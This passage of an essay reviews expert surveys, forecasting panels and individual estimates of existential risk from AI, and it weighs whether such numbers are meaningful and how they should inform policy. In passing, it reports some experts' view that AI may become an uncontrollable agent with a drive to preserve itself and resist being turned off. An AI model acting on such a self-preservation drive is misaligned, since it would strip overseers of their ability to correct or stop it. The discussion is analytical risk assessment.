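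In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. The rest see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. This is close to the dispute over whether AI systems have goals at all, so the experts seem to disagree about what AI is as well as how probable a catastrophe is.

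The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety research, and 63 per cent of the whole sample had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. Field infers that explaining the basic concepts better would help. It may, but worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the same fellowship programme as he did.

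*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey two years earlier, 34 per cent preferred a slower pace and the same share preferred a faster one. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the surveys used different samples and questions. Researchers can also want slower development without thinking that disaster is probable.

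*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median estimate from 241 models, made by 33 developers, that were asked the AI Impacts question. Nine tenths of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than that of the researchers' answers. Their agreement is very weak evidence, because the models were presumably all trained on the same published estimates.

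### Forecasts with dates and conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events, asks more precise questions. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It described two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

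| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are well below half even in the rapid-progress scenario. They also exclude permanent subjugation, the misuse a ruler has most reason to attempt, unless it involves deaths on that scale. The panel's median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, in the same scenario, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That would be very bad, but it could be reversed, and AI might not be the only cause.

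The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave it 70 per cent. They most often expected the cause to be an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, and less often deliberate weaponisation. "Probably" would be a reasonable word for a disaster of that size, but the claim is about a disaster for humanity, which the same experts think is far less likely.

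The panel answered shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, and some members might now give higher estimates. Others had expected warnings to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the population, and might see the attack as the first such warning.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the estimates of 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger. The worried group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, but both groups thought a catastrophe by 2100 was unlikely.

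### Individual estimates

Individual estimates get more attention than surveys and are harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

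Williams's figure sounds the most alarming, but it is his estimate for a case in which nobody does anything about the danger. If he thought that case only 30 per cent likely, it would contribute 21 percentage points to his overall estimate, and he might think the danger much smaller if people did act. Reporting the figure without this condition would seriously misrepresent his view.

Some estimates cover outcomes other than extinction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That could include a war or a lasting tyranny that left most people alive, so his estimate is not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure for extinction. His wording is also broad enough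 to cover misuse, whereas it is unclear whether the short statements about extinction include it.

According to Field, Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. He and Irving both spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade doesn't consider its sample representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to accept. We therefore can't estimate what a typical researcher believes by averaging the estimates of those who speak out.

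### Whether the numbers mean anything

In a 2024 essay for their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or an accepted theory that predicts them. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and in their view putting a number on a guess makes it look more scientific without making it better founded. AI experts know a great deal about building AI, but they have no special evidence about whether it will end humanity.

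A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is right. The Forecasting Research Institute checks its panel's accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. But someone who predicts cybercrime losses well may still be bad at judging the chance of extinction. Because humanity can go extinct only once, we can't collect the hundreds of comparable cases needed to tell a forecaster who rightly says 1 per cent from one who wrongly says 0.1 per cent.

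Some people who estimate the risk concede that it is hard to estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

The usual reply to doubts about such estimates is that people have to act anyway. Carlsmith points out that our actions often amount to bets about the future even if we never state any odds. A government that does nothing about AI acts as if the danger were small enough to ignore, and it has no better evidence for that than people who estimate the risk at 10 per cent have for their figure. Carlsmith also thinks a rough number communicates better than a phrase. For example, when the safety researcher Paul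 Christiano warned in September 2026 of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*), one listener might have taken that to mean 2 per cent and another 40 per cent.

Both sides are partly right. Probability estimates are useful for showing where two people disagree, as Carlsmith's premises do, and for exposing inconsistent beliefs, but they are poor measurements of the danger. If the estimate in a survey rises from 5 to 10 per cent, we can conclude that researchers have become more worried, but not that the danger has doubled.

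### Probable, and likely enough to act on

People leave a building when they smell gas, even though an explosion is unlikely. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how likely the harm is, how much the precaution reduces the danger, and what people must give up to take it.

Suppose a measure would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of its current level. With eight billion people alive, it would save 80 million lives on average if the chance is now 10 per cent, or about 960,000 if it is 0.12 per cent, as the sceptics estimate. A measure with few drawbacks, such as letting outside investigators examine serious incidents, would be worth taking on either estimate. But if the measure also delayed new medicines and ten million people died as a result, it would be worth taking only if the chance is 10 per cent.

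Many disagreements about the odds therefore make no practical difference. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay thought that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance called for much the same policies. In the example, the measure would save 16 million lives at 2 per cent and 136 million at 17, so either figure would justify the loss of ten million. The disagreement between the worried experts and the sceptics does matter, because their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which the measure is justified.

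This reasoning can also be abused. If any tiny, invented chance of extinction could justify any sacrifice, an official could use one to excuse almost anything, including emergency powers. And a drastic measure may increase one danger while reducing the other. A government that merged all the leading laboratories would end the race between them, which might make loss of control less likely, but it would also create something like Project Prometheus. To judge that policy, we would need to know which danger is greater, and hardly any published estimates separate the two.

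A low estimate isn't an argument against acting either. Another reader of the same essay pointed out that forecasters may expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If the experts think a catastrophe is unlikely partly because they expect such restrictions, a government that cited their forecasts as a reason not to regulate would make those forecasts less accurate.
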